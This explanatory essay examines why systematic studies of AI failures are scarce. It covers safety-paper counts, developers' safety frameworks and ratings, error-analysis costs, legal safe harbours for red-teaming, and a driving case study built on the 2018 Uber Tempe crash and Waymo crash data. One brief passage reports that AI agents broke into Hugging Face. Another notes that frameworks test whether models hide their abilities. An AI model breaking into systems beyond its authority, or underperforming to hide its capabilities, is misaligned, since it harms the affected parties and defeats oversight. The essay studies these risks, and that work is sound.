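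Suppose, for example, that limitations are a major focus in 20% of conference papers and 5% of arXiv papers. A sample with equal numbers of each would give 12.5%, but the true share among the 64,110 papers would be 0.13 × 20% + 0.87 × 5%, or about 7%. Researchers could correct for this by weighting the results by source and year. The effect of the keyword search is harder to correct for. Its terms included "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", two ways of attacking a language model, so papers about these weaknesses were more likely to enter the sample.

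The boundaries between the labels are also imprecise. In the final round, the annotators agreed on the exact label with a kappa of 0.57. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.75. The annotators could usually tell a paper that mentions limitations in passing from one that is about limitations, but they were less consistent in choosing between neighbouring labels.

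Even if the count of limitation papers were precise, the share of papers with an error analysis could be higher or lower than 30%. An essay about the limits of language models could get the highest label without examining any outputs. A paper with a careful error analysis could get one of the lowest if its abstract described only the new system.

### Safety papers

Several recent counts cover AI safety research, which overlaps with failure studies but is a different category. One count, published in 2026, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the largest machine-learning conferences. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was assigned to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. Safety papers rose from 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) in 2019 to 999 of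 11,979 (8.3%) in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS had taken place.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks published research, gives a lower figure for earlier years. *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. ETO used a very broad definition of safety, and its machine-learning classifier sometimes includes articles that don't belong.

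Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied only generative AI papers from five leading companies and six American universities. They used a language model to classify the papers and counted work on reliability as well as safety.

| Count | Papers covered | Years | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 55,794 accepted papers | 2019 to 2026 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
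| ETO | AI research with English titles and abstracts | 2018 to 2023 | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers | January 2020 to March 2025 | 12%, including reliability |

Much of the difference comes from the years covered and the definitions used. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the conference count includes 215 safety papers out of 22,661, or 0.9%. ETO's share for nearly the same years is about twice as high, as expected given its broader definition.

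These shares don't measure how common failure studies are, because they also count the many safety papers that propose remedies or investigate how models work. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest subject in the conference count, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Methods for training models to behave as intended come next, with 457. Red-teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities, which are closer to failure studies, account for 341 papers, or 0.6% of all accepted papers. Some of those may describe a new attack and report its success rate without sorting the failures or judging their severity.

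Counts of safety papers also miss failure studies. If researchers sorted 1,000 of the hospital tool's medication lists by type of error, a classifier would probably file their paper under reliability rather than safety. The counts would include a paper on training a model to refuse requests for poisons, even if it examined no failures.

Strauss and colleagues avoid part of this problem by including reliability. They also checked how much research concerns AI in actual use by searching titles and abstracts for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and invented statements. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers addressed these subjects. A keyword search can miss relevant papers, but company research was also moving towards alignment and testing before release. Studies of how deployed systems fail therefore seem much scarcer than the growth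 in safety papers would suggest.

### Developers' searches for hazards

Organisations can study hazards without writing a research paper, so the number of papers doesn't show how common hazard studies are. The main public evidence of such studies by AI developers is their safety frameworks, which describe how the developers will identify and control severe risks.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compared such practices with established risk management. Engineers have many structured ways to find hazards besides FMEA, fault trees and STPA. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a system. For the medication tool, the team would apply "more" to the dose and ask how a list could show too large a dose. They would also apply "no" to the kidney test and ask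 what the tool does when the result is missing.

Ziosi and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers have made comparatively little use of such methods for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They give no count of developers, so this is an expert judgement based on the literature. They say part of the difficulty is that the older methods suit systems with clear boundaries and predictable behaviour.

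That explanation doesn't cover everything they found. Many companies' frameworks mainly cover what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and tendencies such as hiding its abilities. They cover less systematically who can use a model, what it connects to and how people work with it. Ziosi and colleagues class this as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning experts broadly agree on what developers should do. The hospital's outdated medication list is a hazard of this kind, since no test of the model would reveal it.

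Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, attached numbers to these gaps. They worked at SaferAI and scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means that the framework does not mention a practice, and 100% means that it describes the practice to the highest standard. The results for risk identification were low:

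| Part of risk identification | Scores |
|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | Highest: OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% |
| Finding unknown kinds of risk | 0% to 10% for all 12 companies |
| Modelling how a risk leads to harm | 4% to 41%, with Meta highest |
| Overall | 7% to 32%, with a median of 16% |

Nine of the 12 companies monitor two to four areas of risk, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and most don't explain why they chose those areas. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score only 47% for risk identification.

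These scores measure how close the frameworks come to a demanding standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. The researchers discussed their scores until few disagreements remained, so the published figures do not show how closely independent scorers would agree. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third overall. Some companies have since changed their frameworks, including Anthropic, which rewrote its own in February 2026.

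More recent ratings cover testing as well as written plans. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people cause harm, outside testing, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The table compares the grades with those in the summer and winter editions of the *AI Safety Index* (2025).

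| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | D | D− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D+ | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | D | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | F |

Small changes between editions mean little. Z.ai went from F to D+ and back within a year, and some of that movement may come from the graders, who each decide how to weigh the evidence. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom four is more convincing, because it appears in all three editions for the companies the panel graded each time.

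The reviewers' comments address hazard identification more directly than the grades do. One reviewer in 2026 objected that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not discuss how they choose which risks to examine. A reviewer in the summer 2025 edition wrote that the reasoning linking a test to a risk was "usually absent". A company can therefore run many tests, and earn a better grade for them, without searching systematically for what could go wrong.

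### Absent and undisclosed studies

A developer may get a low rating because it does not look for hazards, or because it looks but does not publish what it does. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell which is true from its evidence. Four of the nine companies it rated (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no safety framework. Either explanation could account for that, and for the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found in developers' public documents.

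Sometimes the evidence is in a document other than the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, a search for failures without a fixed list, in research from 2022. They scored only the frameworks, partly because an old paper cannot show whether a company still does what it describes. Similarly, Google's engineers use STPA on ordinary software, but the low score of its AI division, Google DeepMind, does not show whether anyone has applied the method to the company's AI models.

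The choice of evidence can change which company scores higher. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly above Google DeepMind for risk identification, 23% to 22%, because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios in more detail. The Future of Life Institute's panel, which also considered published tests and companies' survey answers, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and Meta a D+.

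None of the 12 frameworks describes a process for discovering new kinds of risk. How strongly this suggests that companies lack such processes depends on how often they would publish them if they had them. If every company had a process and each had an independent 10% chance of describing it, there would be a 28% chance that none of the frameworks mentioned one (0.9¹²), so the omission would be weak evidence that the processes did not exist. If each company had a 50% chance of describing its process, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 4,000 (0.5¹²).

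The higher chance is more plausible for a general description of the process than for the findings. Companies write frameworks to explain how they manage risk, but publishing the findings could help attackers or embarrass the company. The evidence therefore supports a fairly strong suspicion that structured searches for new risks are uncommon among these developers, but we can infer much less from it about how many hazards they have found in private.

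Published commitments can also make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's tests. An independent auditor with access to internal records could check for both kinds of error, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that almost no company has a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

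New laws may not make it much clearer how rare systematic failure studies are. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their commitments but also to make weaker ones, because a company that writes "we may consider a hazard analysis" is harder to fine than one that commits to an analysis before every release.

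## Why capability demonstrations get more attention

A capability demonstration, such as a record benchmark score, is meant to show that an AI system can do something. These demonstrations seem to get more attention than systematic studies of how systems fail. Failure studies may cost too much, or researchers may gain little by publishing them. Other possible reasons are that companies limit access to their systems, findings go out of date, and a single failure can be hard to interpret. The first step, before weighing these explanations, is to check whether demonstrations do get more attention.

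### Vivid failures and systematic studies

One failure that got a great deal of attention came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) reports that members of both parties in the US Congress have proposed bills to regulate AI, particularly since the break-in. Two representatives cited it when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would ask a federal standards agency to develop ways of finding and controlling AI agents. Some of the legislative work began before the break-in. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that two members of Congress released a 269-page draft on 4 June.

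Warnings can spread widely too. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) that his allegations spread rapidly on X and drew in lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI.

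Vivid cases may therefore get more attention than systematic studies, whether they concern success or failure. A reader can grasp a break-in or a record score from a headline, but to understand a failure catalogue, they need to know how the researchers chose the cases, what the categories mean and how many runs there were. Systematic work can still become well known if it produces one striking number. METR's time horizon graph, for example, drew enough attention that Witkin wrote a whole essay against it.

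There is little evidence that capability papers generally get more attention than failure studies. A good test would match failure studies with capability papers from the same year, conference and kind of institution, then compare their citations and news coverage. Matching by institution matters because companies' papers get more citations whatever their subject. In the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected, the five companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the six universities about 22. In safety and reliability research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

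### The cost of an error analysis

A computer can score a benchmark in minutes if it has the correct answers, but a person usually has to read the outputs to sort the errors by type. Researchers who are short of time or money may therefore publish the score without sorting the errors.

*Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about this among people in the text-generation field. It received 72 responses, although many people skipped questions. Of 23 participants who had carried out an error analysis, 13 felt they had lacked resources or reference material, and 22 would consider doing another. Participants also rated nine changes that might make them more likely to include an error analysis in a paper. The table shows how many of 32 participants (31 for page limits) agreed or disagreed, either somewhat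 or strongly.

| Change | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| More time | 26 | 4 |
| More money | 24 | 5 |
| More attention from reviewers | 24 | 2 |
| An existing error taxonomy | 23 | 3 |
| More collaborators | 22 | 3 |
| Dedicated annotation tools | 20 | 5 |
| An available pool of annotators | 20 | 6 |
| A template for crowdsourcing | 19 | 5 |
| A higher page limit | 16 | 6 |

Time, money and attention from reviewers all rank high, and the fewest people disagreed with attention from reviewers. Page limits seem to matter least. Of 30 people, 17 agreed that the work itself was enjoyable and 17 that it was boring or tedious, and nine somewhat agreed with both.

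The respondents probably value error analyses more than their colleagues do. Of the 31 who gave an opinion, 29 called error analyses a valuable part of a paper, and people who see no use for them had little reason to fill in the survey. Van Miltenburg and colleagues also favour error analyses, as they acknowledge, and they drew up the nine barriers that respondents rated.

The main problem with the cost explanation is that studying failures often costs little. Suppose the hospital already knows which 50 of its tool's 1,000 medication lists are wrong. Two pharmacists who each spend ten minutes on every wrong list would need about 17 hours in total. Doing this three times to get the categories right would take 50 hours, which is little compared with the months it takes to build such a tool. Capability tests can cost more, since METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks.

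One survey respondent described error analysis as unnecessary for academic publishing but standard procedure in industry. This suggests that researchers can find the time when the work requires it. If labour was what held error analyses back, they should become considerably more common now that language models do much of the labelling in failure catalogues.

### Publication and citations

Researchers build careers on papers that reviewers accept and colleagues cite. If both groups favour papers that report better performance, a team gains more from raising a score by two points than from explaining the remaining errors.

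*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and recorded every quality the paper presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96 papers, generalisation to new data in 89 and novelty in 77. Only two papers referred to possible negative effects of the research, and one of those did so without discussing them.

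These figures show a strong preference for performance among the field's best-known papers, but they are weaker evidence about how those papers treat failures. Birhane and colleagues looked for mentions of possible harm to society, so a paper could list hundreds of errors and still count as not mentioning negative effects. They also didn't analyse the results sections, where most error analyses would appear. And because they read only highly cited papers, they could not test whether emphasising performance leads to more citations, since less-cited papers may emphasise it just as much. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) used an automated method to extend the analysis to more fields, but left the link with citations to future work.

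*Position* (2024) calls on machine-learning researchers to publish more negative results, which it defines as experiments that fail to reject the usual null hypothesis, for example that a new method is no better than an old one. According to the paper, good performance often counts as reason enough to publish in the field.

Leaving out negative results can make a useless method look good. Suppose 20 teams independently test a method that has no effect, and each has a 5% chance of seeing an improvement by luck. The chance that at least one team sees an improvement is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If only successful teams publish, readers will hear of an advance but not of the other attempts. Van Miltenburg and colleagues trace discussion of this problem in AI back to at least 2003, when Reiter and colleagues wrote about the negative results of a text-generation project meant to help people stop smoking.

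Publishing more negative results would not necessarily produce more failure studies. A negative result can show that a new medication tool is no more accurate than the old one without describing any of the incorrect medication lists it produced. A tool that beats every rival can still make dangerous errors, and a paper that reports only the tool's score won't describe them either.

The reward explanation also has to account for the many papers on limitations, which made up more than 30% of language-model papers by early 2025. Reviewers plainly accept such papers, but they may be less interested in the slower work of sampling and sorting errors. Some conference organisers have tried to change this. In 2018, COLING, a language technology conference, introduced an award for the best error analysis. Several conferences now require a limitations section and give authors extra space for it. Van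 Miltenburg and colleagues say the effect of such measures is still hard to judge.

They go further and propose that any paper presenting a final result with both automatic scores and human ratings should also include an error analysis. Most of their respondents would support this, since 25 of 30 agreed that conference papers presenting a new system as a main contribution should contain one. Some respondents presumably review papers, so they could start asking for error analyses without waiting for a new rule.

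### Access to commercial systems

Outside researchers often can't study failures without a company's cooperation. Strauss and colleagues point out that AI companies hold records of what users asked, reports of safety incidents and results of internal tests. A researcher could run the hospital's medication tool on invented patients, but only the supplier or the hospital could say how many real lists it had written and how many complaints followed.

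Companies also have commercial reasons to keep this material private, because evidence of failures could put off customers, attract regulators or help people sue. Still, Anthropic has published cases in which people used its Claude models for recruitment fraud and malware, and OpenAI has published modest success rates for agents working on its researchers' own tasks. Strauss and colleagues object that companies' disclosures focus on malicious users and cover much less of the harm from ordinary commercial use.

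Even researchers who need no private data may face trouble for testing a public system. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, and some researchers had lost accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can also stop a researcher's other projects.

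Fear of losing access may influence which failures researchers look for. Longpre and colleagues describe an incentive to test mild attacks instead of dangerous ones, and text instead of more disturbing images. If this is common, published studies will understate the most serious failures. But their account comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, so it doesn't show how often researchers have changed or abandoned a study.

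American law adds some uncertainty. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in a blog post with the same title, name two laws that companies could use against researchers: the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers hacking, and a section of copyright law on bypassing technical protections. They note that when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI sought dismissal partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would stop bringing criminal charges over good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover other AI research, such as tests for bias or bad medical advice.

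Restrictive terms have legitimate uses, such as helping companies act against criminals and competitors, and this is the best argument against seeing the terms mainly as a way to avoid scrutiny. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect rivals who extract a model's outputs in breach of the terms. A researcher who sends 10,000 forbidden requests may look much like an attacker in a company's logs. Longpre and colleagues accept that the two are hard to tell apart but think independent third parties could help.

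### Safe harbours and outside audits

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow company rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for the research (a technical safe harbour). A company could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre noted in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had not yet done the same for people studying AI safety.

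Some developers do part of what the proposal recommends. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Cohere already allowed deliberate stress tests, but without an explicit legal promise. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for people who report software flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that choose to adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers and to support them if someone else does.

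OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects and commissions the members of its testing network, some of whom work only five to ten hours a year. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing. It also expects them to do no more than necessary to show that a vulnerability may exist.

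That last condition makes sense for an ordinary security flaw, since one successful break-in shows that the flaw exists. It works poorly for systematic failure studies. Testers might need 300 attempts to estimate how often an attack on the medication tool works, but a rule of minimal testing would require them to stop after the first success.

Lawmakers have mostly turned to official auditors and incident reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its general purpose AI code of practice* (2025) notes that the final version kept a requirement for independent external evaluation despite earlier talk of removing it. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* of the code, signatories recognise that reporting a serious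 incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may ease some of the worry about liability.

In September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the most capable models to report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations. The bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, when Saxena reported that one of its sponsors hoped for one in November. By early November, Anthropic had shared a competing draft with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a system of registered evaluators who would regularly review each large developer and report imminent severe risks within 72 hours.

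An auditor with legal powers could see incident reports and test results that no outsider can get now. But the auditor might check only whether a company followed its own plan, and might not publish enough for others to count or classify the failures. University researchers who test a model uninvited would still depend on the company's terms. Saxena and Baker Botts mention no protection for these researchers in their accounts of the two federal proposals.

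### Failures that disappear with the next model

A failure study can be out of date before it is published. A team might spend a year collecting and sorting one model's errors, and the developer might replace the model halfway through. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite work by Epstein and others on an "AI knowledge gap", in which researchers publish new systems faster than they publish studies of how those systems behave. The problem is worse with commercial models, because a developer can change or withdraw a model while outsiders are still testing it.

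Some failures disappear quickly. Language models once solved almost none of the grid puzzles in the first version of ARC, but now solve nearly all of them. Anyone who had concluded from the early scores that language models could never solve such puzzles would have been proved wrong within a few years.

This history supports a reasonable case for funding capability first. A better model may remove many failures at once, including some that nobody has noticed, while engineers who repair failures one at a time have to find each one. At OpenAI, coding agents' estimated success rate on researchers' two- to four-hour tasks doubled between March and October 2026. A developer that had spent those months cataloguing the March failures might have found that many no longer occurred.

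Other failures have been more persistent. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents' reliability and found that it has improved more slowly than their accuracy. Better models also can't prevent failures that start outside the model, such as an outage at an external service or the hospital's outdated list.

Greater capability can also lead people to use a system more. Suppose a new model cuts the medication tool's error rate from 5% to 1%, and the hospital's owner responds by using the tool at ten hospitals instead of one. If each hospital produces 1,000 lists a month, the number of wrong lists rises from 50 to 100, even though each patient is much less likely to get one.

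How long a finding stays useful therefore depends on what it is about. A study showing that a model can't solve a type of puzzle may be useful only until the next release, while a study of how an approved list becomes outdated will stay relevant until the hospital changes its procedure. Researchers can also keep their work useful for longer by publishing the test cases, so that others can run them on each new model and see which failures remain.

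### Performance and competence

Competence is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this distinction in the 1960s to separate people's knowledge of their language from their speech, which contains slips when they are tired or distracted. An AI system can likewise fail at a task within its competence if the prompt is unclear, a tool is missing or it misreads an image, as happened with some of Mitchell's picture puzzles.

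People have a good reason to pay attention to a success. A tool that works out a difficult dose correctly probably has the ability, while a wrong answer may be due to a poor prompt. Suppose that, given ordinary prompts, a tool with the ability gets such a case right 70% of the time, and a tool without it gets the case right 1% of the time by luck. One success then multiplies the odds that the tool has the ability by 0.70/0.01 = 70, while one failure multiplies them by 0.30/0.99, or about 0.3.

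The result changes if the hospital wants to know whether the tool is reliable. If a reliable tool gets one list in 1,000 wrong and an unreliable one gets one in ten wrong, a correct list multiplies the odds that the tool is reliable by 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1, which is almost no evidence. A wrong list multiplies them by 0.001/0.1, or one hundredth. The table shows how a 50% belief changes in each case.

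| Question | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool able to do this? | 99% | 23% |
| Is the tool reliable? | 53% | 1% |

Researchers studying what AI can do are right to learn more from its successes, but a hospital deciding whether to trust a tool should learn more from failures. It is a mistake to use evidence about one question to answer the other, for instance by treating an impressive demonstration as proof that a product is ready for patients.

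These calculations assume that nobody picked the case for its result. Van Miltenburg and colleagues call hand-picked good outputs "cherries" and bad ones "lemons". A tool that lacks the ability but has a 1% chance of getting lucky on each attempt would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a company's best attempt alone is very weak evidence that its tool has the ability. A reliable tool that writes a million lists would get about 1,000 of them wrong, so a single wrong list on social media is almost no evidence of its error rate.

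Successes are also weaker evidence when a system can get the right answer without the ability being tested, as Clever Hans did. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a tool that guesses is right 25% of the time. One correct answer then multiplies the odds that the tool has the ability by only 0.70/0.25 = 2.8, compared with 70 before.

Whether a poor prompt excuses a failure depends on what the researcher is claiming. To argue that the medication tool cannot adjust doses for kidney disease, a researcher should first try different wordings, more information and better tools. To find out how often patients get the wrong dose, a researcher should use the prompts that hospital staff actually write, including the bad ones.

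## Automated driving, where hazard studies are routine

Automated driving has a federal crash record, two safety standards of its own, and repeated comparisons with human drivers. Four features of the field might explain this. The task is bounded, because the car only has to drive and its developer chooses the roads. Failures can visibly injure people, and injured people can sue. American companies also have to report crashes to a regulator. Because all four features are present today, their effects are hard to separate. In 2018, however, Uber was testing cars in Arizona under rules that required almost no safety information.

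### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's records show how the software classified the woman:

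| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
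| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified the object, it discarded those positions. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It therefore never detected that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

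The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake hard unnecessarily. The operator got no warning when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. After the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

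The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

The National Transportation Safety Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing causes of the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona. People are bad at monitoring automation, and they get worse when the system seldom fails. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the video, even though its few checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy.

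Uber knew that people might cross the road between intersections and trained its operators to watch for them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. But it had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

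Uber stopped road testing the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again had two operators, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away. Engineers removed the one-second pause, made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and turned Volvo's braking back on. Uber also set up a safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

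The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated cars. These assessments were voluntary. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while California alone had given 62 companies permits to test.

### Harm without a malfunction

Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The standard for this kind of accident is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers dangerous behaviour that comes from a system's limits or its intended function, while a separate series, ISO 26262, covers system failures.

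ISO 21448 divides these limits into two kinds, and Uber's software had both. An insufficient specification leaves out something the system needs to handle, such as people crossing away from a crosswalk. Insufficient performance means the system can't do something well enough, such as recognise a woman pushing a bicycle.

Engineers also sort driving scenarios by whether they know about them and whether they are hazardous:

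| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian uses a crosswalk and the car stops | A pedestrian crosses elsewhere and the car can't predict her path |
| Unknown | A situation nobody has considered, which the car handles safely | A situation nobody has considered, which the car mishandles |

For known scenarios, engineers test the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and then the whole vehicle. Because they can't write tests for scenarios nobody has thought of, they also drive or simulate a wide variety of conditions and estimate the remaining risk, partly from how often new hazards still turn up. The ISO standard also includes monitoring after release, when a larger fleet will encounter rarer situations.

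In a large company, one department may know about a scenario that another has overlooked. Uber's trainers prepared operators for jaywalkers, but its software could not represent jaywalking as a pedestrian's goal. A shared list of scenarios could have exposed that mismatch before anyone was hurt.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

The other standard is UL 4600, the *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), from the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories. It requires a developer to write a safety case, which breaks a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It also provides long lists of points to consider.

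Uber could have started with the claim that its Tempe tests did not put the public at unreasonable risk. That claim would have depended on operators braking whenever the software did not. To show that they would, Uber would have needed records of how closely operators watched the road, and those records would have shown operators using their phones.

According to UL, UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and it doesn't cover road testing, which is what Uber was doing in Tempe. "We're not standardizing the product," Phil Koopman, who led the work on the standard, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. A company could therefore write a thorough safety case for a car that many people would consider too dangerous. Still, a reviewer can use the safety case to see which claim the company has failed to support.

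### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Researchers also need a company's mileage to calculate its crash rate. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes its mileage.

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written by Waymo's own researchers. It covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025. The researchers calculated human crash rates from police reports and state mileage figures, matching places, road types and vehicle types as closely as they could.

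Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo. The results also agree with an earlier Waymo paper, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), which found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

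Waymo's 56.7 million miles are still too few to show whether its death rate is lower than the average on American roads. Even if no one had died in those miles, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 5.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, while American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles.

### Disputes over authorship and the human baseline

Waymo's researchers chose the outcomes and the human baseline, and their employer benefits from a good result. The best reply to this concern is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which The Drive describes as a nonprofit backed by the insurance industry. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the study found 81% fewer injury crashes for Waymo's vehicles than for human drivers. Waymo said the study confirmed its earlier peer-reviewed work.

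Insurance claims provide another check, since they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the gap. But Waymo helped write this study too, and outsiders generally have to rely on the company for its mileage data.

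The choice of human baseline greatly affects the result. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with serious injuries at 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Its own rate in San Francisco is 0.02, which is 95% lower than the human rate there but only 80% lower than the human rate in Phoenix. People also crash more often at night, especially at weekends, so Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated human rates by hour and day in *Do time of day and day of week matter*.

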